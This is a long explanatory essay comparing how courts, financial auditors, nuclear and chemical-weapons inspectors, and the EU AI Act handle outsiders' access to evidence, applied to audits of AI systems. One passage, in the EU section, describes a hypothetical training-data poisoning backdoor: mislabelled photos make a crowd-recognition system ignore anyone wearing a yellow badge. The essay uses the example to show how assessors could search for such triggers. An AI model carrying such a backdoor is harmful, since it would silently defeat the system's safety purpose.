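In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI models on its articles without permission. The newspaper also alleged that ChatGPT reproduced long passages from those articles. The *Daily News* and other newspapers brought similar cases, and the courts later combined them.

The newspapers needed to know which of their articles OpenAI had used, but OpenAI withheld the contents of its training data on commercial grounds. Cen and colleagues follow the dispute through the court filings. OpenAI first offered an inspection, setting up two virtual machines, which the court called "the sandbox", where the newspapers' lawyers and experts could search the data. This gave the newspapers access to the data, but they had to find their own articles in a collection that OpenAI knew far better, using machines that OpenAI controlled.

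In November 2024, after the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, all their programs and results disappeared from one of the machines. The newspapers said OpenAI's engineers had erased them, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the sandbox. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, and without those the newspapers couldn't tell from the results where their articles had been used.

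The newspapers also tried to make OpenAI do the work by sending it requests for admission about individual articles. OpenAI counted nearly 500 million requests and insisted on negotiating before it answered any.

The two sides eventually agreed on a narrower method, in which the newspapers supply search terms and OpenAI runs them. One search looks for web addresses, such as those on the *Times*'s site, and the other looks for six-word sequences from the articles. The second search should match even a short fragment of an exact copy, but not a paraphrase that changes at least one word in every six. The address search misses articles that other sites have republished. The newspapers complained that the method would undercount their work.

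Under the new arrangement, the newspapers could no longer explore the data and follow up what they found, as they could in the sandbox. In return, OpenAI, which understood the data, took on the work, and the newspapers no longer had to guess how the data was organised.

### Logs of what ChatGPT told its users

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how often users received passages from their articles. Nearly a year into the case, they learned that OpenAI had not been preserving the logs. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order violated users' privacy, but the district judge upheld it in June.

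The two sides agreed to end the order's general preservation duty in late September. OpenAI kept what it had already saved and continued to preserve logs connected with web domains that the newspapers named. In December 2025 the court ordered it to produce 20 million anonymised logs. Cen and colleagues, whose paper appeared in June 2026, describe the case as still in discovery, with no ruling on whether OpenAI infringed copyright.

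OpenAI had made a similar request for the prompts that *Times* staff had typed into the newspaper's internal AI tool, and for the tool's answers. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) reports that the court refused in September 2025 because the material was not relevant to the main copyright questions and the *Times*'s lawyers would have had to check tens of thousands of entries for privileged information.

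The court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT records because the answers in them might themselves be infringing copies. It excused the other side from producing tens of thousands of records of journalists using an AI tool, because these would reveal little about what OpenAI copied. A simple cap on the number of records would have blocked the more useful request first. The court addressed privacy by requiring anonymised logs instead of refusing access.

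### The Catch-22

Cen and colleagues conclude from these and other disputes that companies resist access with two kinds of argument. Companies say that the other side hasn't shown why it needs the material, and that producing it would expose trade secrets, violate privacy or cost too much. Together these arguments create the Catch-22, in which the requesting party must justify access before the company has to give it, but can't do so without information that only access would provide. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", because a private company controls whether anyone can prove a claim against it.

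A request for data can fail because of how the company defines "model", as happened in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that Workday's software for screening job applicants rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. His lawyers asked for the data that Workday had used to check its model for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The lawyers pointed out that Workday had said in a fact sheet that it had tested the tool for bias, but the judge accepted the company's answer.

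Cen and colleagues list seven things that a developer usually has and its opponent lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, logs of how people use the system, expertise, computing power, and infrastructure (the tools for working with the rest). Disputes mostly concern the first four, but a party that wins access to these may be unable to use them without expertise, computing power and tools. The newspapers, for example, had access to the training data for 150 hours and still could not establish which articles it contained.

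One kind of access can also be useless without another. In Houston, teachers challenged a secret formula that helped their school district decide whom to dismiss. Their expert saw part of the source code under a protective order but couldn't reproduce any teacher's score. Each score depended on test results for other teachers' students across the district and state, which the expert did not have.

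Staged access can make the Catch-22 worse if the early stages are too narrow. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners allege that the insurer's automated tools subjected Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. The magistrate judge split discovery into phases, starting with which tools State Farm had. The company produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that it used nearly two dozen tools. Its witnesses did not say whether anyone had tested the tools for racial bias, because its lawyers objected that such questions belonged to a later phase. State Farm then asked the court to rule, on that record alone, that the homeowners could not sue on behalf of a larger group. In June 2025 the court refused and ordered the next phase to begin.

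A staged audit has the same weakness if the developer can fault the auditor for not answering questions that the first stage did not allow. A judge could prevent this in *Huskey*, but an audit agreement would need a clause to prevent it.

### Replacing one kind of access with another

Cen and colleagues argue that a party can often get the evidence it needs through a different kind of access from the one it requested. Good documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests might partly make up for limited access to a model. A developer worried about exposing its source code might instead offer internal test results and a supervised session with the system. The substitute may cost more to use, but both sides may still prefer it if it protects the developer's most sensitive material.

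The word search in the *Times* case is a substitute of this sort, since it lets the newspapers look for copying without possessing the training data. But whether a substitute works depends on what the party seeking access needs to find out. Mobley's lawyers asked Workday for records of who had applied, how the software had scored them and who had advanced. Workday offered the data used to train part of its software to recognise job skills, but only the applicant records could show whether the software rejected older or Black applicants more often. Cen and colleagues draw their argument from cases like these, though Goyal, Cen and Ho have measured some of the trade-offs in experiments.

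### A test that compares benefit with risk

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test to help judges decide such disputes. The judge first compares what each side has, and rejects the request if the requesting party could already prove its claim without more access, or if it could not prove it even with everything the other side has.

The next step compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the party reproduce the basic facts of its legal claim. For an applicant who alleges discrimination by hiring software, the baseline might be the ability to query the software, the instructions the employer gave it and a sample of anonymised applications. The request passes if

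benefit of the request ÷ risk of the request ≥ benefit of the baseline ÷ risk of the baseline.

The benefit is what the requesting party would have to spend to recreate the access for itself. The risk is what the other party could lose, adjusted for how likely the loss is.

If the request passes, the company can propose an alternative, such as a secure sandbox or a search it runs itself. The alternative must let the requesting party prove the same point and have a ratio of benefit to risk no worse than that of the original request. The company can also keep the material secret and accept an adverse inference, like the one Judge Scheindlin let the jury draw against UBS.

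Cen and colleagues illustrate the test with a publisher that has saved several chatbot answers containing large parts of its paywalled articles. The developer says the model was only predicting ordinary journalistic language. The publisher passes the first step because it has a valid claim but can't rebut this explanation from outside. Baseline access would be enough to query the relevant models and reproduce articles systematically.

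If the publisher then asked for more, the court would probably refuse access to the full training data or the model's weights, since they add a great deal of risk for little extra evidence. It might allow a search of the training data, unless the developer made a strong case that the search would endanger its business. It might also allow access to anonymised user logs, as evidence of how widely the articles had spread.

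The publisher might also ask to query older models. If models released before an article appeared can't reproduce it, but later models of similar size can, ordinary prediction is a poor explanation for the later models' output. If the developer replies that it has retired the older models and that running them again would cost too much, it could instead offer a search of the training data by web address or word sequence.

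The test can reject the form of access with the larger net benefit. Suppose that querying the models has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2, a ratio of 5, while searching the training data has a benefit of 40 and a risk of 10, a ratio of 4. The search fails the test, even though its benefit exceeds its risk by 30, compared with 8 for the queries. To pass, its risk would have to be 8 or less. A judge who asked only whether the benefit outweighed the burden would probably allow the search.

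The test becomes stricter as the baseline becomes safer. Anyone can already query a public chatbot, so letting the publisher do so adds almost no risk. If the baseline risk is 0.1 instead of 2, the ratio rises to 100, and the search passes only if its risk is 0.4 or less. The publisher would then struggle most to get further access when the baseline gives it little that it didn't already have.

A requesting party could also get around the test by combining requests. An item with a benefit of 10 and a risk of 4 has a ratio of 2.5, which fails the original threshold of 5. If the party adds a low-risk item with a benefit of 20 and a risk of 1, the package has a ratio of 6 and passes. A judge would have to assess each item separately to prevent this.

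A practical advantage of the ratio is that benefit and risk don't need a common unit. The judge in the publisher's case would only need to decide that the search was four times as useful and five times as risky as the queries, without putting a monetary value on evidence.

Even those comparisons are hard to make, and it isn't clear who could make them. The developer knows what its secrets are worth but has a reason to exaggerate, and the publisher hasn't seen the evidence that it hopes will prove its case. Cen and colleagues accept that nobody can know in advance how much a piece of evidence would help, which is partly why they measure benefit by the cost of recreating the access. That works for a model or a dataset, which a rich enough party could build for itself, but not for something like the chatbot engineer's memo about private clinics, which an auditor who had never read it couldn't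 recreate at any cost. The judge faces a similar difficulty at the first step, which requires predicting what a party could prove with material that the party hasn't seen.

Judges now often take such estimates from the company. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case brought by authors, the judge refused to order production of some raw training data because it was "massive compared to the datasets actually used". The phrase came from a passage in Meta's technical paper on why the company had preferred a smaller set of better examples. Other judges have been more sceptical. In a case over Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud, a state agency said that checking contractors' emails for privileged material would cost $1.5 million. The court ordered production anyway, noting that the agency controlled that cost. Sampling, as in *Zubulake*, can replace some guesses with measured figures,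 but only after a judge has allowed a small search.

### How courts reduce the advantage of knowing more

Courts already have several ways to deal with a party that holds both the evidence and the knowledge needed to understand it. The most common is the protective order, which gives the other side access to a secret but limits who may see it and how they may use it. In *Chubbs*, the California Court of Appeal explains that, under the state's rules for criminal cases, a judge can examine an expert's employment history before allowing access. The judge must reject an expert whose business interests compete with those of the secret's owner, unless no other expert is available.

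The terms of an order can make access nearly useless. According to the Appellate Division, Cybergenetics had offered to let Pickett's expert read TrueAllele's code under supervision, with no internet access and only handwritten notes. Any mishandling, even by accident, would bring an automatic liability of $1 million, and the defence would need $3 million of insurance. Perlin himself estimated that reading the code at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The court took this as evidence that merely reading the code was not a real inspection.

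The court preferred terms closer to those Pickett's lawyers had proposed. The expert would work on a standalone computer supplied by Cybergenetics, but could use software to examine the code and could copy short excerpts for a report. Nobody with an interest in a competing product could take part. The court also noted that Northern California's model order for patent cases, in which companies routinely inspect each other's code, contains no automatic financial penalty. It left the final terms to the trial judge.

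Patent lawyers also make long programs manageable by splitting the review between two experts, as Spearman, a trial judge in Seattle, describes in the ruling *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law on Motion to Compel TrueAllele*. A specialist in the subject identifies which function of the program matters to the dispute, and a software engineer then concentrates on the code for that function. An auditor could divide the work in the same way. For example, a doctor could identify the medical decisions that an engineer should trace through a chatbot.

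Unlike these arrangements, a neutral expert can help a party that doesn't already know what to inspect. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert who works for the court instead of either side, and both sides can question that expert about the findings. The expert can look through confidential records that the requesting party may not see, so that party doesn't have to describe the crucial document in advance. A judge can also appoint a special master, often a retired judge or an experienced lawyer, to supervise discovery and settle disputes as they arise. In civil cases the parties normally pay for the expert and the special master, which can be a serious burden for the poorer side.

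In *State v. Chun*, a 2008 case about a breathalyser, New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered the manufacturer to disclose its source code for independent review, and outside analysts found significant errors. Defendants in later cases could benefit from the inspection without repeating it. Independent review is therefore attractive when many people depend on the same program, as they do with a widely used AI model.

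A court can also place more of the burden on the party that knows more about the data. In the Michigan case, according to Cen and colleagues, the state agency proposed to produce its records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning the printouts. The lawyers who wanted the records said a single database query could extract them. The court held that the party in control of the data had to take the lead in proposing whose files to search and which search terms to use, and could not use its superior knowledge to obstruct the other side.

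Despite this duty, the party in control may still leave out the places that matter. The authors suing Meta learned of an internal database only because a document Meta produced linked to it. The database showed that the company had approved acquiring data from sites the US government had listed as piracy markets. The judge ordered a search of the database in November 2025, five months after he had ruled for Meta on whether its training was fair use.

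When a company refuses access, a court can stop it, or whoever relies on its product, from benefiting. The trial judge in *Chubbs* tried this by excluding the TrueAllele results. The judge in the Houston case did not order disclosure of the formula. He reasoned that if a public body uses a formula that employees can't check to make important decisions about their jobs, the remedy is to end the policy and leave the formula secret. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

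An adverse inference can work similarly in an ordinary civil case, but its strength depends on how much the court is willing to assume. Cen and colleagues would let a company choose between disclosure and an inference, and a company with that choice will choose the inference whenever its records are worse than what the court would infer. For example, a developer whose logs show that its chatbot reproduced a publisher's articles a million times would rather have the court infer that this happened "sometimes" than disclose the logs.

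## Company accounts, nuclear sites and chemical plants

Courts mostly decide how much access to allow after a dispute has begun. For financial auditors and arms inspectors, rules set the initial level of access in advance. A company's auditor may see everything relevant from the first day, while an arms inspector may see certain declared places and must give a reason for going further.

### Full access to a company's books

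International auditing standards, which most countries use in some form, make full access a condition of starting the work. The British version is the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 210* (2016). Before an auditor takes the job, the company's management must agree to provide all the information it knows of that is relevant to the accounts, provide anything else the auditor requests, and let the auditor question any employee without restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must normally turn the job down.

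Management's duty to provide whatever it knows to be relevant reduces knowledge asymmetry, because the auditor is entitled to relevant documents without having to name them. Under a similar clause, the chatbot company in the earlier example would have had to volunteer the engineer's memo about private clinics, if its managers knew of the memo and saw that it was relevant to the audit. They could still hide it, but they would be breaking an agreement instead of taking advantage of a request that didn't cover it.

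In many countries, managers who withheld records from an auditor would be breaking the law. Britain's Companies Act gives auditors a right of access to the company's books at all times and makes it a crime to knowingly mislead them. AUASB's *ASA 210*, an Australian auditing standard, notes that the country's company law requires officers to give the auditor access to the books. In the United States, the standards for auditing listed companies make management responsible for providing all financial records, and federal rules forbid directors and officers to mislead the auditor.

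### What a refusal costs the company

If a company refuses access after the audit has started, International Standard on Auditing 705 requires the auditor to ask management to reconsider, inform the board, and look for other evidence that would settle the same point. The auditor's next step depends on how much the missing evidence matters.

Suppose a furniture maker won't let its auditor into one warehouse, and no other evidence shows what is inside. If the warehouse holds a significant but limited share of the stock, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, approving the accounts except for a possible error in that stock. If it holds most of the stock, the auditor should resign where that is practical and legal, or else issue a disclaimer stating that it can give no opinion. American standards for listed companies are stricter when the client itself imposes a significant restriction, and the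 auditor should then ordinarily give no opinion.

A company can't easily avoid a full audit by asking for a less thorough check halfway through. The Financial Reporting Council says the auditor may agree only if there is a reasonable justification. If the auditor refuses and management blocks the original audit, the auditor must withdraw where the law allows and consider whether to tell the owners or a regulator.

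Under these rules, the company bears the consequences of refusing access. The lack of evidence is enough to change the report that lenders and investors read, without the auditor having to prove or even suspect that the warehouse is empty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept accounts if the audit opinion is qualified for lack of access, so a listed company that obstructs its auditor may then breach its duty to file audited accounts.

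An auditor's refusal to approve accounts can have severe consequences for a company. In June 2020, EY refused to approve the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed. Wirecard's shares lost more than 60% of their value that day, and the company filed for insolvency a week later. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts in earlier years, so a right to full access does not guarantee that an auditor will use it well.

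The penalty works because the law requires the company to have an audit. A developer that volunteers for an audit can end it over a request it dislikes, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the auditor from explaining why. The developer is then in the same position as one that never agreed to an audit. The adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend has the same weakness, because it does a developer little harm if nobody was expecting a report.

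### Nuclear sites: more access to settle a question

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In routine inspections, its inspectors visit sites the state has declared, compare the records with the material, take measurements, and leave seals and cameras between visits.

The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes a serious gap in this system. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme in Iraq that annual inspections of its declared facilities had almost entirely missed. Those inspections could show whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete.

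In 1997 the IAEA's members adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing obligations. The IAEA's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), the version for 13 European Union countries, expands what each state must declare to include every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, exports of specialised equipment, and plans for the next ten years. Inspectors therefore know much more about what exists before they ask to see any of it.

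The protocol bars the agency from checking all this information mechanically or systematically. Inspectors can instead make extra visits, called complementary access. The reason they need for a visit depends on the place.

| Place | Reason that justifies a visit |
|---|---|
| Any part of a declared nuclear site, a uranium mine, or certain stores of nuclear material and waste | A selective check for undeclared material or activities, with no particular suspicion |
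| A former nuclear facility | Confirming that it is out of use |
| Other places the state has declared, such as an equipment factory | A question about whether the declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in it |
| Anywhere else the agency names | The same kind of question or inconsistency |

Nuclear inspectors get access in stages to a place that the state has not declared. They begin with environmental samples, such as soil, water or wipes from surfaces. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results do not resolve the question, and anything more needs the state's agreement.

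The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and a list of what the inspectors will do. If the inspectors are already at the site for an inspection, two hours' notice is enough, or less in exceptional circumstances. When a visit concerns a question or inconsistency, the state gets a chance to explain before the agency asks for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In either case, the agency cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain.

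The agency has to show much less than the "specific deficiency" that the judge demanded in *Schulte*. It only has to identify an open question, and it decides for itself whether the question justifies a visit. But it can't force its way in. If a state cannot provide access to a place away from its nuclear sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, such as by letting it take samples from neighbouring land. If a state refuses outright, the agency's board can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council.

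A state can also stop applying the protocol. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran began applying it provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's orders, after almost three years of American sanctions.

### Hiding the secret but not the evidence

A state can ask for managed access, which conceals sensitive details during an inspection, to protect commercial secrets, keep people safe, or avoid spreading knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The arrangement must still let inspectors do what is needed to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

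In a guide for governments, the IAEA (2014) explains that before inspectors arrive, officials can walk through the site with its operator and decide which equipment to cover, which computer monitors to switch off and which work to pause. At one site, security staff accompanied the inspectors and helped them take photographs that left out sensitive objects, then checked the pictures with them.

If a factory covers a machine to keep its design secret, inspectors can still check for signs of nuclear work by measuring the radiation around it and wiping nearby surfaces for traces of uranium. Black-box access similarly protects a model's weights, but it also hides some of the evidence from auditors.

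The guide also describes a case in which inspectors could not get in on time. One state had listed a building on a nuclear site, described only as "space debris observation". Inspectors already at the site gave two hours' notice to enter. The operator had no key because the building belonged to a ministry, which controlled the equipment remotely from a distant city and sent staff only twice a year. An official flew in with the key but could not arrive within working hours. The inspectors sealed every possible way in for the night and finished the inspection the next day.

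Because of the seals, the inspectors lost little from the delay. An audit agreement could give auditors similar protection by requiring the developer to keep disputed records unaltered until someone decides whether the auditor may read them. The newspapers suing OpenAI obtained a court order preserving ChatGPT's logs, but only about 17 months after the *Times* sued.

### Challenge inspections of chemical plants

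The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also allows inspections beyond the routine ones at declared sites. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections but cannot start a challenge inspection itself.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a report on a workshop of 28 experts, notes that the treaty requires a state requesting an inspection to have only a "concern" about a possible violation and sets no standard of evidence. The request must still identify the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the concern.

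The OPCW's Executive Council can protect an accused state by voting to stop an inspection request that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It has 12 hours to do so and needs three quarters of its 41 members, or 31 votes. The accuser and the accused cannot vote but still count towards the 41, which makes a request harder to block. If the council does not meet in time, the inspection goes ahead. American courts generally do the opposite with contested requests to exceed a cap, refusing them unless the requesting party persuades a judge.

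The requesting state draws a perimeter around the site, and the accused state has 24 hours after the inspectors land to propose a different one. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the alternative to contain the whole original area. The accused state must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, and negotiations can continue there for another 72 hours. If the negotiations fail, the accused state's perimeter applies, but that state must let the inspectors inside the original perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival.

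A state that refuses to agree can gain time but cannot take the suspect building out of the inspection. The delay may still help the state, because inspectors can monitor the exits and check vehicles while they wait but may not search departing staff or their personal cars. Tucker notes that staff could take incriminating documents out with them, and that a larger perimeter gives the state more places to hide things.

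Once inside, the inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods that could work and go further only as they consider necessary. In this form of staged access, the inspectors decide when they need the next stage, but they still have to negotiate access to each place. The state must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches, but it may protect national security and unrelated secrets. It can remove papers, cover equipment, or limit the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals are present.

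If the state withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means. It must also try to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. British officials who ran trial inspections at government sites concluded that they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. These were rehearsals by a cooperative government, but they make it harder for an AI developer to argue that it can protect its secrets only by refusing access.

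The inspection can last up to 84 consecutive hours. This is close to a presumptive time limit, but any extension requires the inspected state's agreement, and no judge or mediator can overrule a refusal. The inspectors' main recourse is their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their job.

### Five rooms out of fifteen

Tucker describes a fictional inspection that the workshop discussed. In it, the United States suspects an invented country of making chemical weapons at an industrial complex. One building is a research laboratory with 15 rooms. Officials say that confidential government work rules out full access, and let the inspectors enter five rooms chosen at random by room number. All five are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a hallway and asks to see it. The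 officials refuse, saying that inspectors may visit only the rooms already drawn.

Random selection stops the officials from steering inspectors towards harmless rooms, but if only one of the 15 rooms contained illegal work, a draw of five would miss it two times in three. Inspectors would have to enter 14 rooms to have at least a 90% chance of finding it. If three rooms contained illegal work, a draw of five would miss all of them only about 26% of the time.

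The officials' position is also weaker than they claim. Under the treaty, random selective access lets inspectors pick a set number of buildings "of their choice", and the same principle applies inside a building. A team with that freedom could have saved one of its five choices for the high-security area. The officials still had to make every reasonable effort to show that the ten unseen rooms were not being used for a violation. They could have covered the confidential work and let one inspector look in from each doorway.

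The next day they refuse to allow samples from drums that seem to contain chemical waste, and instead offer samples of the outflow from the site's waste-treatment plant. The outflow samples contain none of the chemicals that would point to weapons production. But they can show only what has gone through the plant, and the waste in the drums may not have. Like Workday's offer of training data in place of applicant records, the substitute fails because it provides evidence on a different question.

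When the inspection ends, the accused country declares that the inspectors found no credible evidence, calls the request abusive and demands compensation. State Farm similarly relied in *Huskey* on a record that its own objections had kept incomplete. Because the inspectors must report on their access, a reader can see that "nothing found" applies to only five of the fifteen rooms.

The same arithmetic also applies to the random samples of logs that Brundage and colleagues suggest. A random sample is a good way to estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but it will probably miss a single revealing memo. An auditor allowed to see a fixed number of records could draw most of them at random and keep the rest for following up leads.

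### Why no state has demanded one

No member state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 24 years, and none appears to have done so since. Some states have suspected violations without requesting one. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but had not asked for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. The UN and the OPCW investigated attacks there through special missions rather than challenge inspections.

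The threat of an inspection may still deter some violations, though it evidently did not deter those in Syria. Tucker says a government might hold back from requesting an inspection because the request is a serious political act, may require it to reveal intelligence sources, and may lead to an inspection in return. The workshop's participants thought many countries would take a request without private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face". Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, states should also first try to resolve their doubts with each other whenever possible, though they keep the right to demand an inspection. But talking first can warn a violator to clear away the evidence.

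Complementary access at nuclear sites avoids much of this difficulty because the IAEA requests it as part of its normal work and doesn't have to accuse anyone. The agency describes inspectors who walked around one site with a satellite image and asked about shapes in it that did not match what they saw. One was a shed that had since been demolished, and another was the shadow of a tree.

This suggests that AI audits should treat requests above the cap as routine. If a request implied that the developer was hiding something, an auditor who hoped to be rehired might never make one, however low the formal standard was.

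### How well the comparisons fit AI

Writers on AI audits have borrowed most directly from financial auditing. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, use it as their model and call for government-mandated audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under official oversight. They argue that the lack of agreed standards and legal mandates weakens existing AI audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and product-testing laboratories, and conclude that AI developers could do the same. They also want AI auditors to be supervised by a body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. However, they would match access to the audit's scope and intended level of assurance, rather than adopt the accountants' default of full access.

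That caution is reasonable because a model's weights are the product itself, and anyone who copies them has the model. A furniture company's accounts may contain secrets, but nobody can copy the company by reading them. An auditor's right to examine weights would therefore need tighter controls than a right to examine accounts.

Financial auditors also have settled standards. The Financial Reporting Council requires them to confirm, before they start, that the company is using acceptable accounting rules, because otherwise they would have nothing suitable to measure the accounts against. Those rules also help them judge how much a refusal of access matters. The furniture company's auditor can compare the closed warehouse with the total stock, but an auditor who cannot see a model's training logs may be unable to tell whether the gap is minor or makes the audit worthless. The financial approach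 fits best when a developer has made a narrow, measurable claim, such as a figure for computing power.

Arms inspectors have a different advantage, because they know roughly what a violation looks like. The chemical treaty lists particular substances, so a laboratory can report whether a sample contains any of them and reveal almost nothing else about the factory. The word search in the *Times* case works similarly, because the newspapers know which articles they are looking for. It is much harder to design such a narrow test for whether a model would deceive its users, since nobody has a complete list of the ways it might. Even chemical inspectors often face some ambiguity. Tucker thinks they are unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of anomalies.

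Physical evidence is also harder to remove than digital records. A state with 24 hours' notice may struggle to dismantle a uranium plant and clean every surface, but a developer could delete or alter logs in minutes. An audit agreement that copied the inspectors' notice periods would therefore have to require the developer to preserve records before it received notice.

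## European Union law: deeper access after other means fail

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also gives outsiders access in steps. The steps are defined by the kind of material rather than the number of requests, and the trained model is the hardest to reach. Under the Act, an outside assessor who wants a closer look may first have to show that every lesser method has failed, whereas a nuclear inspector needs only an unresolved question.

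### Documents and data first, the trained model last

The Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that identifies people from their faces or helps to diagnose illness. For some of these, the company needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell the system. A notified body is an outside assessor, often a commercial testing firm, that a national authority has approved. The company chooses and pays the assessor.

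The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure. The assessor begins with the technical documentation and, where relevant, also gets full access to the data the company used to train and test the system. If doubts remain, it can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the company's do not satisfy it. It can see the trained model and its parameters only if it makes a reasoned request, needs this access to assess the system, and has exhausted "all other reasonable means" and found them insufficient. This access is still subject to trade secret law.

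Suppose a company sells software that picks out banned supporters in a stadium crowd. The assessor learns from the documents that the company bought many of its training photos from an outside supplier. Among those photos, the assessor finds several hundred mislabelled ones of people wearing the same yellow badge. Someone may have planted them to create a backdoor that makes the finished system ignore anyone wearing that badge. The Act requires high-risk systems to be protected against such tampering.

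The company tests the software on people wearing the badge and it works normally. The assessor then runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures. If the software failed more than about once in 1,000 photos like these, the assessor would probably have seen a failure. But the tests reveal little about a trigger that never appeared in them, such as the badge worn together with a cap. With access to the model's parameters, the assessor could use gradients to search for triggers. Its reasoned request would describe the suspicious photos and explain why further ordinary tests would not show whether such a trigger exists.

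The earlier steps delayed the assessor but also helped it here, because the training data gave it something specific to look for. Full access to data can also make up for not knowing which documents exist. An assessor with the medical chatbot's training data could discover the reliance on private clinics without the engineer's memo, if the data recorded where each conversation came from.

The annex does not specify who decides whether the other means are exhausted, but the assessor has a strong position because it can refuse the certificate. The company can appeal, but it cannot sell the system in the meantime. The company must also declare that it has not filed the same application with another notified body, which prevents it from using two at once, though apparently not from withdrawing and trying a more lenient one.

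### Few systems, and later than planned

Most high-risk systems do not go through a notified body. Companies that make software for hiring, credit scoring or school admissions check their own compliance, so the Act would not require an outside assessor to examine a tool like Workday's before it went on sale. Companies that make biometric systems can also avoid outside assessment if they follow approved European standards in full. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment procedure for those products, which often involves a notified body.

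The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Biometric systems and the other uses listed in the Act now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI in regulated products, which would probably include the medical chatbot, has until 2 August 2028, a year later. For such products, the Omnibus kept the steps in Annex VII, including the condition for access to the trained model.

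Therefore, no company has had to go through these steps yet, and it is too early to know how strictly assessors will interpret "all other reasonable means".

### Source code for regulators

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, must meet a similar condition to get source code. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to the documentation and data sets of high-risk systems, limited to what they need for their work. For source code, they must make a reasoned request and show that they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Tests and checks based on the data and documents must also "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

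The word "or" makes this condition easier to meet than the one in Annex VII. An authority doesn't have to try every other method first if it can show that testing won't answer its question. However, the provision covers source code and does not mention parameters. In a neural network system, the code may show how the company trained and ran the model, but most of what the model learned is in its parameters.

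The Omnibus gives wider powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. The Office now also supervises most AI systems whose developer built the underlying model, as well as AI within very large online platforms. For these systems, it can order access and explanations, inspect premises in the EU, question staff and appoint outside auditors. It can also order a company to keep data and documents, to prevent their deletion during a dispute over access. A company that defies a binding request for information or an inspection order risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

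### From written questions to testing a general-purpose model

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have their own procedure. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

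The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office go on to evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. To check whether a developer is complying with the Act, the Office must first find the information from Article 91 insufficient. To investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, it can evaluate the model without that step, typically after an alert from the Commission's panel of scientific advisers. In both cases the Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

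The law therefore requires the Office to exhaust written questions first in an ordinary compliance check, but not when it suspects a serious danger. This is sensible because a developer can take weeks to answer questions while people keep using the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. It requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" and doesn't require the Office to try black-box access before asking for more. The Commission can ask for access to an interface to the model, its source code, its weights or the computers that host it. It can also ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and a low cap on queries could break this rule.

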